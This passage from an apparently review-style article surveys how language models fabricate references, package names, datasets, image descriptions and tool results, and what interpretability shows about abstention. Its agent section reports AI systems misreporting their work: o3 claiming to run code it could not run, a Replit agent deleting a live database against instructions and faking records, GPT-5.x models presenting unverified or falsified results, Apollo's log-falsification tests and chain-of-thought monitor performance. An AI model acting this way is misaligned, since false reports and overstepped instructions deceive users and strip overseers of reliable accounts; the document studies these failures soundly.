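Three of the four base models fabricated less when asked for citations. This is hard to explain by pattern continuation alone, because base models only continue text. They may treat the request as one more sentence to continue rather than an instruction to carry out. Naboulsi acknowledges that instruction-following could explain the rise after post-training. If so, the pattern explains what an invented reference looks like, but models supply one on request largely because of post-training.

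Naboulsi's experiment is also the closest evidence on required output fields, such as a form with a compulsory box for the DOI. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) reports fabrication rates between 10.2% and 98.4%, and 35.3% among the five models first released in 2026. Its prompts explicitly asked for complete bibliographic details, but it didn't compare them with looser prompts, so we can't tell how much the required fields contributed. The paper also warns that rates in ordinary use may differ.

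### Obscure subjects and long lists

Linardon and colleagues chose three disorders that have been researched to different extents. GPT-4o made up 6% of its references on major depression, 28% on binge eating disorder and 29% on body dysmorphic disorder. For each disorder, the team asked for a general review and a specialised one on digital treatments. The specialised review had a higher share of made-up references for binge eating disorder (11 of 24, against 6 of 36) but a lower share for body dysmorphic disorder (4 of 17, against 10 of 31). Across all three disorders, the difference between general and specialised reviews was not statistically significant.

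These percentages come from only six texts. The significance tests treat each reference as a separate observation, but references in the same text share a context and may be correlated. The tests therefore probably make the differences between disorders look more certain than they are.

Other studies support this. Naser found the lowest rate of unmatched citations in artificial intelligence, at 26.6%, and the highest in structural engineering, at 50.1%. Asking for "recent and influential" references instead of "seminal and foundational" ones raised the rate in all ten models, by 19 percentage points overall. Recent papers have had less time to appear in other documents, and some were published after the training data ended. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) cites work by Niimi in which accuracy rose with the logarithm of a paper's citation count. This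 fits the singleton account, since a highly cited paper appears many times in the training text.

Asking for a fixed number of items should make fabrication more likely. If a model has learned of eight relevant papers and the user wants twenty, it has to repeat itself, fall short, pad the list with less relevant papers or make up the rest. Linardon and colleagues asked GPT-4o for at least 20 references in every review, although they note that only about a dozen clinical trials of digital treatments for binge eating existed. GPT-4o made up 11 of the 24 references it supplied for that review. It supplied only 17 for digital treatments of body dysmorphic disorder, so it did not always meet the requested number.

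Because every prompt had the same minimum, Naser's study can't isolate its effect. The two GPT-5 models gave fewer than half as many citations as most of the others and had the two lowest shares of unmatched citations, which hints at an effect. But the hint is weak, because GPT-5-nano ranks only fifth of the ten models when near misses count as real. The effect of a fixed number therefore remains an inference.

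### Invented references in published papers

Some invented references end up in the scientific literature. Zhao and colleagues checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from three preprint servers and PubMed Central, an archive of journal articles. They searched for each title in two large indexes and then in Google Scholar. Titles can fail to match for ordinary reasons, such as formatting errors, so they did not call any single unmatched reference a fabrication. They counted only the excess over the unmatched rate from before language models were widely used.

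By August 2025 the excess was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, a server for the social sciences. Zhao and colleagues estimate 146,932 hallucinated references for 2025, assuming the trend continued to the end of the year. Most were spread thinly over many papers. When the team traced bioRxiv preprints to their published versions, 85.3% of the nonexistent references were still there.

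These rates are much lower than those in the experiments, probably because authors find many of their references without a model and remove some of the false ones. The link to language models rests on timing and correlation. Fields with more signs of machine-assisted writing had higher rates (r = 0.44), but nobody observed how the references got into the papers. The method also counts only nonexistent titles, so it misses real titles listed with the wrong authors.

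### Invented packages

Code also has slots to fill, such as the package name after "pip install", a command that installs Python packages from a public registry. In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen and colleagues (2025) collected 576,000 code samples from 16 models. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named and 21.7% of those that open models named did not exist. The models invented 205,474 different package names.

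Many of these names recur. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had led to a false name and ran each one ten more times. The same name came back all ten times for 43% of the prompts and never came back for 39%. A name that recurs is useful to attackers, who can register it and fill the package with malicious code, a practice known as slopsquatting.

In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) repeated the study in April 2026 with the same prompts and five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they named did not exist, about the same rate as the best commercial models in 2024. All five models invented the same 104 names. An earlier version of the paper had listed 127, but 26 of those turned out to be correct import names for packages registered under different names.

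At least 23 more of the suggested names had belonged to malicious packages that the registries removed. A model may have learned those names from real code or security reports, in which case they are outdated, not fabricated. People registered about 1% of the false names within six months, whether or not Churilov's list had made them public.

Invented references recur much less than invented package names. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* found that models rarely reproduced fabrications already in circulation and generally made up different ones. In Naser's data, 16.5% of titles that only one model produced matched a real paper, compared with 95.6% of titles that three or more models produced. Invented references probably recur less because their pattern leaves more to fill in. A package name often combines two or three familiar words that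 describe the task, while a reference has a long title, several authors and a string of numbers.

### Requests that name something nonexistent

The models in the package studies invented the false names themselves, whereas *Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) put them in the prompt. Its benchmark has 270 programming requests that nobody could fulfil, because they involve a nonexistent package, a contradictory requirement or a mathematical impossibility. Another 91 requests are similar but solvable, often with a real package in place of the fictional one. Dasu and colleagues collected 6,137 answers from 17 open-weight models and had them graded by Claude Opus 4.6, which agreed with human verdicts on 94% of a sample of 138.

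One request was for help with "dotenv-vault-lite", a fictional JavaScript package for loading settings from a file. DeepSeek-V3.2 responded with an installation command, configuration options and a security tip. Sixteen of the 17 models failed on this prompt. The user supplied the package name, but the options had no source, so they count as fabrications.

The models wrote code with no basis in reality for 54% of the impossible requests and refused 31%. In most of the remaining cases they answered soundly, for instance by correcting a misspelled name. On the solvable requests they hallucinated 5% of the time and wrongly refused once in 1,547 answers. Since the two sets differ mainly in whether the request can be met, this is good experimental evidence that a false premise makes models fabricate more often.

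Fabrication rates depended heavily on the form of the false name. Models fabricated in response to 94% of requests for fictional JavaScript packages, but only 14% of requests with a misspelled real name. A misspelling is close to a name that appears many times in the model's training data, whereas "dotenv-vault-lite" follows the naming pattern and contains no error to correct. Larger models hallucinated less, mainly on theoretical impossibilities, where the rate fell from 84% in the smallest group of models to 32% in the largest. On plausible things that do not exist, it fell only from 88% to 61%. Dasu and colleagues tested no closed commercial models, so these rates may not hold for the strongest current systems.

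Wording may matter too. Requests for an example "for our internal docs" had a hallucination rate of 64%, against 43% for requests that began "I'm learning" and the name of a programming language. The gap between the documentation wording and the two most question-like wordings was 21 points, with a 95% interval of 8 to 34. But each request appeared in only one wording, so the groups also differ in what the users wanted, and Dasu and colleagues call this part of their analysis observational.

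Models did worst on JavaScript in this benchmark, but all five of Churilov's models invented Python package names more often than JavaScript ones. The two studies measure different failures, so a model may seldom invent a JavaScript package unaided and still accept almost any fake one that a user mentions.

### Associations that override the prompt

A prompt can also contain enough information to exclude an answer that the model gives anyway. Hu and colleagues use the example of a physicist who "did not formulate the theory of special relativity". Asked to choose between Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein, a model may still pick Einstein, because the training text so often mentions him together with relativity. They call the frequent association a shortcut, and derive this approximate relation:

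P(shortcut answer) / P(right answer) ≳ (f_s / f_r) × (c_s / c_r)

Here f_s and f_r are the frequencies of the two associations in the training text, and c_s and c_r are the probabilities that each association, once active, leads to its answer. If the shortcut is 50 times as frequent and c_s and c_r are equal, the odds are at least about 50 to 1 against the right answer. The derivation assumes that the rest of the prompt does not shift the balance between the candidates. The result depends heavily on this assumption and would not hold for a model that makes good use of the word "not". Hu and colleagues acknowledge that stronger evidence in the prompt can outweigh the shortcut.

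The test used 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gave a description that fitted both scientists, then one fact that ruled out one of them. When the models had only the two names to choose from, they were wrong between 2.5% and 37.2% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6, on a low reasoning setting, got 23.9% of the questions wrong. In 61% of those cases, it had correctly answered two separate questions about the deciding facts, so missing knowledge does not explain all of its errors.

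When the prompt included profiles of both scientists, the models nearly always followed the profiles. Six of the eight model settings made no errors, and the worst was wrong 3.4% of the time. Models erred less often when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, so fame alone did not explain the errors.

The better evidence that learned associations can override the prompt comes from 500 everyday choices. In a typical case, the model must choose whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The short distance suggests walking, but the car has to be there. Error rates were 3.6% for Gemini, 8.8% for GPT, 16.2% for Claude and 36.4% for DeepSeek. The questions were designed to contain a tempting shortcut, so these are not rates for ordinary use. Hu and colleagues had no access to the training data and could not measure how frequent the associations were. They exclude open-ended fabrication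 from their claims, and both tests offered a choice between two answers. It is therefore only an inference that the same tendency leads a model to put a prolific researcher's name on a paper that does not exist.

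## Invented datasets, results and descriptions of missing files

A language model can invent a table of 300 patients much as it invents a reference. Some users ask for invented data, perhaps to test software or to support a conclusion they have already chosen. Such data become a fabrication only when somebody presents them as real. In other cases, the user expects the model to work from something it never received, such as an image that failed to upload or the results of a failed web search, and the model answers as if it had received it.

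### A clinical trial made to order

In November 2023 a group led by the ophthalmologist Giuseppe Giannaccare published a letter about fabricated data for a clinical trial that never took place. According to Pesquisa FAPESP, a Brazilian science magazine, the group made up the data using GPT-4 with Advanced Data Analysis, a tool that let the model write and run Python programs. The invented results were for two kinds of corneal transplant in patients with keratoconus, a disease that deforms the cornea. Penetrating keratoplasty replaces the full thickness of the cornea, while deep anterior lamellar keratoplasty leaves the innermost layers in place.

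The data favoured the lamellar operation, as the prompt required. *ChatGPT Created a Fake Dataset With Skewed Results* (2023) reports a P value below 0.001 for the difference in both corrected vision and a measure of astigmatism. If the two operations were equally good, a difference this large would occur by chance in fewer than one in a thousand trials. AIScholar's *ChatGPT generates fake data set to support scientific hypothesis* (2023) notes that the conclusion was wrong.

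A program can easily produce a low P value just by drawing one group's results from a distribution with a better average. With 150 patients in each group and averages half a standard deviation apart, the expected difference is 0.5/√(2/150), or 4.3 standard errors. A difference of 3.3 standard errors is enough for P < 0.001.

*Nature* asked two researchers, Jack Wilkinson and Zewen Lu, to screen the dataset with techniques for checking whether trial data are authentic. According to Medical Device Network, they found patients whose names did not match their sex, and no link between patients' vision before and after the operation. Wilkinson, a biostatistician at the University of Manchester, said that every GPT-made dataset he had examined so far was "pretty poor". In a blog post, *Can ChatGPT generate a RCT dataset that isn't recognized by forensic experts?*, Matthias Wjst argued that a credible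 dataset is much harder to make than *Nature*'s coverage implied. He later joined members of the original group in a larger test.

### Statistical marks of invented numbers

For that test, Taloni, Coco and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets Created With a Large Language Model*, had GPT-4o produce 12 datasets for three fictional eye studies. They ran 304 forensic tests on them, and 103 (33.9%) found a mark of fabrication. The main ones were these:

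| Mark | Times found |
|---|---|
| Patient's name does not fit the recorded sex | 12 |
| First visit falls on a weekend | 12 |
| Correlation between study variables below 0.1 | 12 |
| Age wrongly calculated | 9 |
| Repetitive pattern in last digits | 7 |
| Suspicious shape of a distribution | 6 |
| Lack of uniformity | 4 |

Several of these marks are visible only when columns are compared. For example, a list of names and a list of sexes can each look ordinary but contradict each other in many rows.

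The test of last digits does work on a single column. If an instrument measures finely enough, the last digit of a reading is mostly noise, and each digit from 0 to 9 should turn up about equally often. Suppose a column of 200 readings has 38 that end in 7, four that end in 0, and the rest spread evenly over the other digits. The expected count for each digit is 20. The chi-squared statistic adds up the squared differences from 20, each divided by 20, and comes to 29.0. For genuine readings, it would exceed 27.9 only once in a thousand times. Anyone using the test needs to know something about how people took the measurements, because a nurse who rounds to the nearest 5 will also produce uneven last digits.

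A model can match averages and formats more easily than the relations between columns, partly because a table has far fewer averages than relations. A table with 20 numerical columns has 20 averages but 190 correlations between pairs of columns. Ten yes-or-no columns have ten averages, but specifying how often each combination of answers occurs takes 1,023 numbers. Published papers also usually print means and standard deviations, but seldom all the correlations or the rows themselves, so a model has probably learned much more about typical averages than about how the values in a row relate to each other.

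Vision before and after an operation illustrates the problem. If the two measurements have standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and a correlation r, the standard deviation of the change is

√(s₁² + s₂² − 2r·s₁s₂)

Suppose the scores before and after treatment each have a standard deviation of 10 and their true correlation is 0.7. The standard deviation of the change is then 7.7. If a forger gets both columns right but draws them independently, the correlation is near zero and the standard deviation of the change rises to 14.1. Some of the invented patients will then improve or deteriorate by implausible amounts, although the averages before and after are exactly as intended.

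Independent columns would also explain the very weak correlations that Taloni and colleagues found. With 300 patients, about 92% of the correlations between unrelated columns fall between −0.1 and 0.1. A short program that draws every column separately would give this result, but it is only an inference that GPT-4o made its data that way.

Taloni and colleagues then used their findings to write detailed instructions for a custom version of GPT, which produced 12 more datasets with fewer marks of fabrication. Only 14 of 304 tests (4.6%) found a mark, and four of the datasets passed as authentic. If every check had been a significance test at the 5% level, genuine data would have set off about 15 false alarms, so 14 would hardly look suspicious. But some of the checks, such as the one for weekend visits, are not significance tests. The instructions also came from the same kind of analysis that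 was used to test the new datasets. The improvement therefore shows that the model can satisfy known checks, and a relation those checks don't cover could still reveal that a dataset is fabricated.

An older experiment, whose fake data did not come from a language model, suggests how to find such relations. *Detecting fabrication in large-scale molecular omics data* describes adding 50 fake samples, made by three methods, to genetic measurements from 100 real tumours. Machine learning and digit frequencies separated real from fake almost perfectly. A program trained on real and fake samples can detect relations that neither the forger nor the investigator has thought of, though it may do worse on fakes made by a method absent from its training examples.

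*The detectability paradox*, which studied written clinical reports rather than numerical data, found that experts could tell generated reports from human-written ones with 60% accuracy, compared with 98% for an automated classifier.

### Images that nobody supplied

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) at Stanford wrote 200 questions about images, in 20 categories, and sent them to several models without the images. One was about the type of fracture in "this chest X-ray". The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, were not asked to invent data, but they confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average.

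The descriptions were very specific. Gemini 3 Pro gave the number of a Texas licence plate as BYR 3342 and counted 98 people in a crowd. Asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. Asked about an object in the sky, three models described Saturn, Mars and the Moon, each with suitable features such as rings or a polar ice cap. The details within each description were consistent with one another, as they are in invented references.

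Asadi and colleagues call these descriptions mirages rather than hallucinations, because the model invents the input and then reasons from it, instead of adding false details to a real input. A mirage can lead to a correct answer, but it is still a fabrication in the sense used here, because nothing supports the model's claim to have seen an image.

To measure the rate, Asadi and colleagues had GPT-5 check whether each response mentioned a missing image or expressed uncertainty. They counted every response that did neither as a mirage. This would include a general answer that described no image and mentioned no problem, so the measured rates may be somewhat too high.

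Small additions to the prompt made mirages much more common. Tests of this kind often include an instruction to base statements on "the visual evidence in the data", which improves results when there is an image. When there was no image, the instruction raised the mirage rate of most models to between 90% and 100%. The models noticed the missing image more often in ordinary chat interfaces than through the programming interface, which Asadi and colleagues take as a hint of added safeguards. But when they added "Number of attachments: 1" to the prompt, mirages became about as common in the chat interfaces as through the programming interface. These results fit the account of prompts as patterns, since both phrases normally accompany an image.

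The medical examples are the most worrying. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe a nonexistent image and give a final diagnosis, 200 times for each of five kinds of image: a skin mole, a heart tracing, a brain scan, a chest X-ray and a pathology slide. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most frequent results, but diseases together were much more common, including melanoma, carcinoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

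The prompts probably contributed to this, because they stated that there was one attachment and requested a diagnosis in a marked field. The rates of disease may not hold for a looser question. Disease is also more common in the images that medical texts discuss than among a doctor's patients. Still, a patient whose photograph fails to upload could get a diagnosis of melanoma instead of a request to send it again.

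### Silence about the image, or an instruction to guess

Asadi and colleagues then tested four models on six benchmarks, sets of questions that developers use to measure how well models understand images and video. Without the images, the models kept on average 70 to 80% of the accuracy they had with them, and between 60 and 99% on individual benchmarks.

These percentages include lucky guesses. One of the benchmarks, on radiology, has 430 test questions, all yes-or-no. A model that scored 75% with the images and guessed at random without them would score about 50%, keeping two-thirds of its accuracy. The paper's own counts also do not support its claim that accuracy without images always exceeded what the images added. In the section on cleaning the benchmarks, Gemini 3 Pro answered 335 of 1,042 microscopy questions (32.1%) correctly without images. It scored 68.8% with images, so they added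 36.7 points. The counts may come from a separate run.

Even so, the wording of a question about an image can be enough for a model to answer correctly and give a convincing account of the image without having access to it. Asadi and colleagues took a small language model that couldn't process images and trained it on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat all the large models that had access to the X-rays, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Some of its explanations were indistinguishable from the genuine ones.

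GPT-5.1 answered the questions from three benchmarks without their images under two conditions. In one, the normal prompt did not mention that the image was missing. In the other, an added passage told the model that the image was missing and asked it to make its best guess and give its reason. Accuracy was lower on all three benchmarks when the model was told to guess. On the benchmark that covers 30 academic subjects, GPT-5.1 did better without the notice in 23 subjects, worse in five and equally well in two.

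Asadi and colleagues infer that the model operates in two ways. When the prompt implies an image, the model uses hidden regularities in the questions as well as obvious clues, and when it has to guess, it reasons more cautiously from the text. This is plausible, but they did not examine the model's internal activity and describe their account of the mechanism as inferential. The extra passage also included a request for a reason, and it followed a prompt that still contained the instruction to answer from the image, either of which could have affected accuracy.

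The comparison shows that GPT-5.1 responds to being told that the image is missing, but it does not measure how often the model would have abstained, because both prompts required an answer. A guess made on request is also more honest than the same answer backed by features of an imaginary scan.

Asadi and colleagues suggest that a probable cause is training on an image, a question and the right answer. If the model can predict the answer from the question alone, it can reduce its loss without using the image. They have not tested this explanation by changing the training.

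### Missing-image tests at OpenAI

OpenAI tested its own models for the same behaviour by removing the images from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about scientific charts. It reported the results in GPT-5's system card, a document about the model's capabilities, risks and safety tests. An earlier model, o3, gave answers that OpenAI classed as deceptive 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the version of GPT-5 that reasons at length. Both are reasoning models, which write a long chain of intermediate text before answering.

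OpenAI had trained GPT-5 for this situation. The company removed important content from requests, disabled tools or set impossible tasks, and rewarded the model for admitting that it could not do what the user wanted. The test resembles this training, so the 9% may not apply to other kinds of missing input. Asadi and colleagues include GPT-5 among the models that frequently described nonexistent images, although they used different questions and a different scoring method.

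The improvement did not last. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, splits the missing-image test by how strictly the prompt prescribed the form of the answer. The table gives the failure rates from both cards, along with two tests of agents. The cards are only roughly comparable because OpenAI updates its models and tests.

| Test | o3 | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
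|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing image | 87% | 9% | | |
| Missing image, strict format | | | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Missing image, lenient format | | | 34.1% | 54% |
| Browsing tool broken | 61% | 11% | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| Coding task impossible | 47% | 17% | 17.6% | 25.6% |

If a strict prompt tells the model to output only an integer, the model has to break that instruction to report that there is no chart. OpenAI concludes that GPT-5.2 prioritized the instruction. This is more direct evidence about required fields than the studies of references provide. But the format is only part of the explanation, because the rate still rose from 34.1% to 54% with lenient prompts. For GPT-5.1, the format made almost no difference. A rule about format therefore increases fabrication only in some models, probably depending on how their developers trained them to weigh it against admitting that something is missing.

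None of these rates measures whether a model detected that the image was missing. A model can write "7" because it didn't detect this, or because it did and still followed the format.

### Work that an agent never did

An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps and calls tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. The tools return their results to the model as text. When a tool fails, the next step still needs a result, and the model may make one up.

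In OpenAI's browsing test, every call to the tool returned an error, so the models could not read any web pages. They invented the information they should have looked up. OpenAI classifies this as deception, which it defines as a mismatch between what a model tells the user and its internal reasoning or actions. That definition covers false reports regardless of their cause. OpenAI suggests that some of this behaviour comes from deceptive text in the pretraining data and some from reinforcement learning that rewarded models for fooling imperfect graders. The fall from 61% to 11% after training does not show which of these caused o3's failures, since rewarding honesty could reduce deception from either source.

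In April 2025 the research organisation Transluce reported that a pre-release version of o3, which had no tool for running code, had falsely told users that it ran Python programs, in one case on a 2021 MacBook Pro. When a user objected that a supposed prime number was not prime, the model blamed a copying error. Transluce suggested several causes, including training that rewards correct final answers and the model's loss of access to its reasoning from earlier turns. Without that reasoning, the model would have to reconstruct its method when a user asked how it had reached a result, and most people who write about computing use a laptop for such work. On this account, the laptop story is a plausible continuation and doesn't require a plan to deceive. Conversations alone are not enough to identify which cause was responsible.

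The case of the Replit coding agent is harder to interpret. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur, reported that the agent had deleted a live database despite an instruction to make no changes. He also said that it had created thousands of records of fictional people and covered up bugs with fake data and reports. The agent wrote that the deletion was irreversible, but he restored the data. The fake records stood in for real users, and the fake reports for tests that should have passed. "Covered up" is Lemkin's interpretation. The agent's explanations and apologies are weak evidence of a motive, because the model generated them too, in response to an accusation.

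Chains of thought offer better evidence, where developers can read them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) describes a case from the company's own research in which GPT-5.6 Sol edited a draft to state, falsely, that an equation had been computed and verified. When someone challenged it, the model found that the script just assigned the known target value and that the relevant integral had never produced the result.

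According to OpenAI's automated monitor, which reads the chain of thought, the model knew at the time that this was false. If the monitor is right, the model did more than overlook a gap, which may be all that happened in the missing-image tests. It is still unclear whether the model was trying to mislead anyone or to finish the task. OpenAI reports other instances of fabricated research results, which it suspects come partly from the model's greater persistence at the highest reasoning settings. It says absolute rates remain low.

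According to the same card, when OpenAI gave the models unreliable tools or impossible coding tasks, GPT-5.5 often wrote in its reasoning that it would answer as though it had made the changes. This is fairly direct evidence that it knew its report was false. In the cases OpenAI reviewed, GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning contained no stated plan to conceal the failure. The model recognised that the tools were unavailable, treated the failure as temporary, looked for workarounds or planned to be open about the problem, and then sometimes presented unverified work as finished. But these were cases that OpenAI's monitor had missed, so they are likely to be the ones in which the reasoning looked innocent.

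Automated monitors can also flag fabrication where there is none. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the share of ordinary conversations flagged for fabricated facts appeared to be higher than for the previous model. OpenAI suspects that some of these flags are false alarms caused by removing identifying details from the conversations. In coding tests, GPT-5.5 also acted more often than the previous model as though existing work was its own. An agent that does this may give a false account of its actions even though the work itself is real.

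False reports of all kinds are much less common in ordinary use than in tests designed to provoke them. In a representative set of conversations, OpenAI's monitor flagged 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5's as deceptive. On a separate set with known answers, 81% of the monitor's flags were correct, and it caught 84% of the deceptive responses. OpenAI reports a rate of 1.6% for GPT-5.2. These deception rates include overconfidence and other problems along with invented facts and tool results, so the rate of fabrication alone is lower.

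Varying a model's goal can reveal more about its motive than counting false reports. In Apollo Research's *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)*, GPT-5 acted deceptively in 3.4% of runs of a log-falsification test when the prompt stated its goal weakly, and in 21% when the prompt presented the goal as the only thing that mattered. A stronger goal should not matter so much if the model were only filling a gap with the most plausible text, though the emphatic wording could itself evoke stories in which someone cheats. GPT-5 also reasoned about how the test environment would be graded in 48% of samples, so it is harder to know how it would behave outside a test. The experiment concerns altered logs, and nobody appears to have run the same comparison with a missing image or a failed search.

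## What happens inside the model when it answers instead of abstaining

When a model describes an image that nobody supplied, the description doesn't reveal whether the model had detected that the image was missing. Researchers with access to the model's parameters can look for evidence in the numbers it computes before it answers. A transformer keeps a long list of numbers for each token. In every layer, attention heads and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) add their outputs to this list, and its final version determines the scores for possible next tokens. The lists contain signs of whether the model can recall anything about the subject of a question. Researchers can make some models abstain or fabricate by changing these lists.

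### Familiar and unfamiliar names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for such signs in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. They asked two of the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They discarded the rest. The labels are rough, since a model can guess a fact correctly or fail to recall one it has learned.

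They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks each list of numbers into features. Only a few of its many features are active at a time, and the texts that activate a feature often suggest what it responds to. In the middle layers, some features responded almost only to known entities and others almost only to unknown ones, across all four types of entity. One was active on "LeBron James" and "12 Angry Men", and another was active on the nonexistent "Wilson Brown" and "20 Angry Men".

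Ferrando and colleagues tested whether these features affect behaviour by asking the chat version of the smaller model 100 questions about unknown entities. When they strengthened the unknown-entity feature, the model declined almost every question. When they altered the model's parameters so that no component could activate that feature, it declined far fewer. Strengthening the known-entity feature reduced refusals slightly, and in one example the model then made up an answer about Wilson Brown, whom it had previously declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B. The changes were also about twice the size of the model's normal activity in those layers, so the results are better evidence that the features can affect behaviour than of how much they usually affect it.

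The autoencoder was trained on the base model, yet its features changed refusals in the chat model. Pretraining therefore seems to produce a representation of whether a name is familiar, which post-training then connects to refusal. This representation also affects recall. Certain attention heads that retrieve facts about a name attended less to the name when the unknown-entity feature was strong, even when the name was known.

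Ferrando and colleagues also searched for features that predict a wrong answer when the model does not decline. They measured success by AUROC, here the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer scores higher than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect predictor gives 1. Their best feature, in a chat model with 2 billion parameters, reached 0.732. That feature also responds to sentences about undisclosed information, such as a report that the cause of a fire is still under investigation. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) describes another measure, Internal Confidence, which needs no extra training. It estimates, before the answer begins, whether a question lies within what the model has learned.

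### A default refusal that familiar names suppress

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) presents evidence that, in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a familiar name suppresses a refusal that would otherwise happen, rather than an unfamiliar name triggering one. When a user asks the assistant a question, "can't answer" features are active by default and favour an answer that begins with an apology. Features for known entities inhibit them. If a name is familiar but the model has not learned the fact in question, the known-entity features may still suppress the refusal, and the model then produces a plausible answer.

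Anthropic's researchers tested this by strengthening or suppressing the features:

| Question | Intervention | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which sport does Michael Jordan play? | None | Basketball |
| Which sport does Michael Jordan play? | Suppress "known answer" features | Sometimes a word such as "Underspecified" |
| Which sport does Michael Batkin play? | None | Declines |
| Which sport does Michael Batkin play? | Strengthen "known answer" features | A seemingly random sport, such as chess |
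| Name a paper by Andrej Karpathy | None | A famous paper that he did not write |
| Name a paper by Andrej Karpathy | Strongly suppress "known answer" features | Eventually declines |

The Karpathy case is the most informative because the error occurred without any intervention. Karpathy is a well-known AI researcher, and the known-entity features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers asked for a paper by a less well-known colleague, the model declined. On this account, fabrication should be most common when a name appears often in the training text but the requested fact appears rarely, as with an obscure paper by a famous author.

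The evidence comes from a handful of prompts on which the method worked well. The interventions had to be strong compared with the features' normal activity, and activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan, so the circuit is probably only part of the mechanism.

Other models may have the opposite default. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that the small models it studied attempted an answer by default, and answered wrongly when they went ahead without the necessary fact. The paper suggests that post-training determines which default a model has. Claude 3.5 Haiku's behavior is consistent with this, since without the chat format it continued "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball".

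Refusals for lack of knowledge also share internal mechanisms with refusals of harmful requests. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compared the two on 213 sets of closely matched examples. It found that they share a commitment to refuse, and that features specific to each type emerge in the final layers. An intervention that makes a model decline more questions may therefore act on refusal in general, without changing the model's record of what it has learned.

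### The commit-abstain margin

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) ask why a model answers a question despite internal signs that the question is unanswerable. They call such an answer an unsupported commitment and look for the model components that produce it.

They first divide the model's vocabulary into two sets. The abstention set has 17 tokens that begin phrases such as "Unfortunately, I don't have enough" or "Unclear from the given context". All other tokens form the commitment set. For an input x, the commit-abstain margin is

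Δ(x) = z_c*(x) − z_a*(x)

where z is a token's score before softmax, c* is the highest-scoring token in the commitment set and a* the highest-scoring one in the abstention set. A margin of zero or more means that the model favours answering, and a negative margin means that it favours abstaining.

At a temperature of 1, a margin of Δ makes the top answering token e^Δ times as probable as the top abstaining one. In the Corran Mill table, "4" had a probability of 0.80 and "unknown" 0.01, so the ratio was 80 and the margin was 4.4. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' examples, Qwen 3.5 4B answered an unanswerable question with a margin of 3.25, which makes the answering token about 26 times as probable as the abstaining one.

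Since every component adds its output to the same list of numbers, the margin is also a sum:

Δ(x) = κ(x) + v₁(x) + v₂(x) + … + v_K(x)

Here v_k is the contribution of component k, and κ covers the input's initial numbers and some constants. A positive v_k raises the top answering token relative to the top abstaining one. For example, if κ is zero, the early components contribute +6 in total and the late ones contribute −4, then the margin is +2 and the model answers. The sum treats the final rescaling of the list as fixed, which is a simplification.

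Nguyen and colleagues measured the margin in ten chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families. They used 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks. KUQ includes questions about unsolved problems and future events. SQuAD 2.0 has questions that the accompanying passage does not answer, and MuSiQue has questions that need several documents, one of which is missing.

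Across all models and benchmarks, the margin had a mean AUROC of 0.811, so a random answerable question had a higher margin than a random unanswerable one about 81% of the time. Differences in wording are unlikely to explain the whole result. Questions about the future tend to sound different from questions about the past, but the mean was highest (0.858) on MuSiQue, where questions are unanswerable because a document is missing.

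Still, 27% of unanswerable questions had a margin that favoured answering. The opposite error was about as common, since 29% of answerable questions had a margin that favoured abstaining. Models with a low rate of one error tended to have a high rate of the other:

| Model | Unanswerable, but the margin favours answering | Answerable, but the margin favours abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 11% | 45% |
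| Llama 3.1 8B | 21% | 45% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 36% | 9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 41% | 25% |
| Mean of all ten | 27% | 29% |

These models fabricate partly because the margin separates the two kinds of question imperfectly. A stricter threshold would therefore prevent some fabrications but cause more needless refusals.

### Finding the components

To find the responsible components, Nguyen and colleagues gave each candidate a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies its output. They adjusted only the gates, not the model's own parameters, to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then continued from the result in two separate runs, one with a constant pressure to open every gate and the other with a constant pressure to close them.

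Nguyen and colleagues classified a component as commitment-promoting if its gate stayed open under pressure to close, and as abstention-promoting if its gate stayed closed under pressure to open. If the gate changed with the pressure both times, they classified the component as irrelevant. They repeated the procedure from ten random starting points and kept only components that had the same role in at least eight runs.

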